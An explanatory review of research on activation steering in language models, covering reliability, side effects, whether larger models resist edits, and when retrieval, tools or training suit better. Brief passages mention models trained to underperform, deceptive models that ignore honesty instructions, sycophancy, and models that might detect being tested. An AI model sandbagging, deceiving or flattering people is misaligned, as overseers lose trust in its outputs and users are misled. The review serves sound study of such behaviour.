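Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered responses from three small models, using 150 concepts and a wide range of strengths. Depending on the model and method, 11 to 23% of attempts added the concept and still answered the prompt. Weak edits had no effect, while strong ones ruined the answer. The best strength varied a lot between concepts, so an average over strengths understates what careful tuning could achieve. Formatting, such as adding emojis, was harder to steer than tone or persona. The models can certainly write emojis, so this is another case where steering failed to elicit an ability they already had.

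One explanation is that a single direction represents some behaviours poorly. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences within each pair of examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of example were well separated along the resulting vector. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods on up to 36 models and found that their effects also varied substantially between models.

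A successful edit can also change behaviours it wasn't meant to change. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards about 50 behaviours and scored every response on 67 behaviours. On average, an edit significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions changed scores by less than 0.01. Much of the pattern in the side effects came from a single trade-off between longer, more detailed answers and terse ones.

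Steering towards one trait can affect a second trait differently from how steering towards the second affects the first. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarity between two vectors is symmetric, so it can't predict such differences. A vector that looks unrelated to refusal may still weaken a model's refusals. Using only runs without steering, Ong and colleagues correctly predicted whether a large side effect would be an increase or a decrease 68 to 78% of the time.

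Raj chose edits that lowered scores by at most 3 percentage points on each of three standard tests. On new questions, 73% of these edits still changed the intended behaviour and stayed within the 3-point limit. But average accuracy on GSM8K, which Raj had not used to choose the edits, fell by about 10 points.

Raj also tested three behaviours in free writing, scored from 0 to 4. Steering against sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) lowered its score from 2.29 to 1.35. Steering against hallucination (making things up) raised its score slightly, from 1.86 to 2.08, and steering towards hallucination also raised it slightly. One possible reason is that a model needs no extra knowledge to stop flattering people, but to stop making things up it needs either the answer or a way to detect that it lacks one.

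### Do larger models resist?

A 2026 post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, suggests that steering gets harder as models grow. It tested Gemma 3 models of several sizes by steering them towards wrong answers, using vectors from pairs of words such as "Sydney" and "Canberra". It looked for steering strengths at which a model gave the wrong answer but could still solve simple coding problems. This range was narrower in larger models. When asked what type of bird a caracara is, the larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer, "owl".

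The evidence is thin because it comes from only three factual questions, five coding problems and the simplest kind of vector. A commenter who used a different kind of edit reported no clear decline up to 12 billion parameters. The author suspects that facts are harder to override in larger models because these models recall them through more layers and with more redundancy. If so, testers would find it harder to make a larger model believe something false, such as that nobody is testing it. This might matter less for an edit that pushes a model towards what it already stores.

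Large models can also recover from steering partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B away from its task. In 3.8% of cases, the model broke off with words like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the subject while the steering continued. Smaller models did so less often. Models that can recover this way might also resist steering meant to improve their answers.

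### What alignment needs from outside the model

The argument for aligning models by editing activations is that pretraining teaches a model to represent the differences between honest people, liars and flatterers, because it has to predict text written by all of them. If the model already represents honesty, making it honest means choosing among behaviours it can produce, which takes little information. Picking one of 1,000 possible dispositions takes about 10 bits, far less than a steering vector can hold.

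Several findings support this. Truth directions for simple statements seem to exist before post-training, and one edit can restore nearly all the ability of many models trained to underperform. Steering can also reduce sycophancy in free text. Edits could also be useful even if prompts usually work better. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* points out that an instruction to be honest may not stop a deceptive model from behaving badly, while an edit acts on the model's activations directly. Comparisons of steering with prompting on cooperative models don't test this case.

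One argument that these methods have limited reach is that making a model honest doesn't make it accurate. An honest model reports what it has learned, even when what it learned is false. Inference-time intervention made answers about obscure people more cautious but rarely more correct. Human preferences are also more varied than a single trait, and some are too specific to be in the weights, such as a company's new refund policy, even if the model understands what a refund is. An edit towards "following company policy" can't supply the number of days a customer has to return a coat. Someone could train an edit to store that number, but that would add new knowledge to the model.

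Suppose a pharmacy uses a language model to answer customers' questions. A customer insists on the wrong dose, and the model agrees, even though the right dose is stored in its weights. Prompting or steering against sycophancy may be enough to fix this. Letting the model reason before it answers may also help.

If the manufacturer recalled the medicine last week, making the model more honest won't supply that fact. At best, the model can warn that its information may be out of date. To answer the question, it needs retrieval, which means searching a collection of documents and adding the relevant passages to the prompt. An activation edit is a poor substitute, since models could rarely use the facts that Jumle stored in a vector.

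Tools are better for information that changes by the minute or has to be exact. The pharmacy's stock database can show how many boxes are left, and a calculator can work out a dose from a child's weight. The model must still be able to call the tool at the right time and use the result. If it has that skill but seldom uses it, an edit or an instruction may be enough to bring it out.

Training makes sense when the gap is too broad to fill one question at a time, for instance if many customers write in a language the model barely reads. No experiment so far has shown an activation edit teaching a large model a skill that broad. Fine-tuning on new facts can damage the model's recall of old ones, so the pharmacy would have to test the model on both.

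It is often unclear whether a model lacks a fact or merely fails to recall it. A pharmacy that is unsure whether its model knows a dose can put the dosing leaflet in the prompt. The leaflet supplies the dose if the model doesn't know it and adds little overhead if it does.
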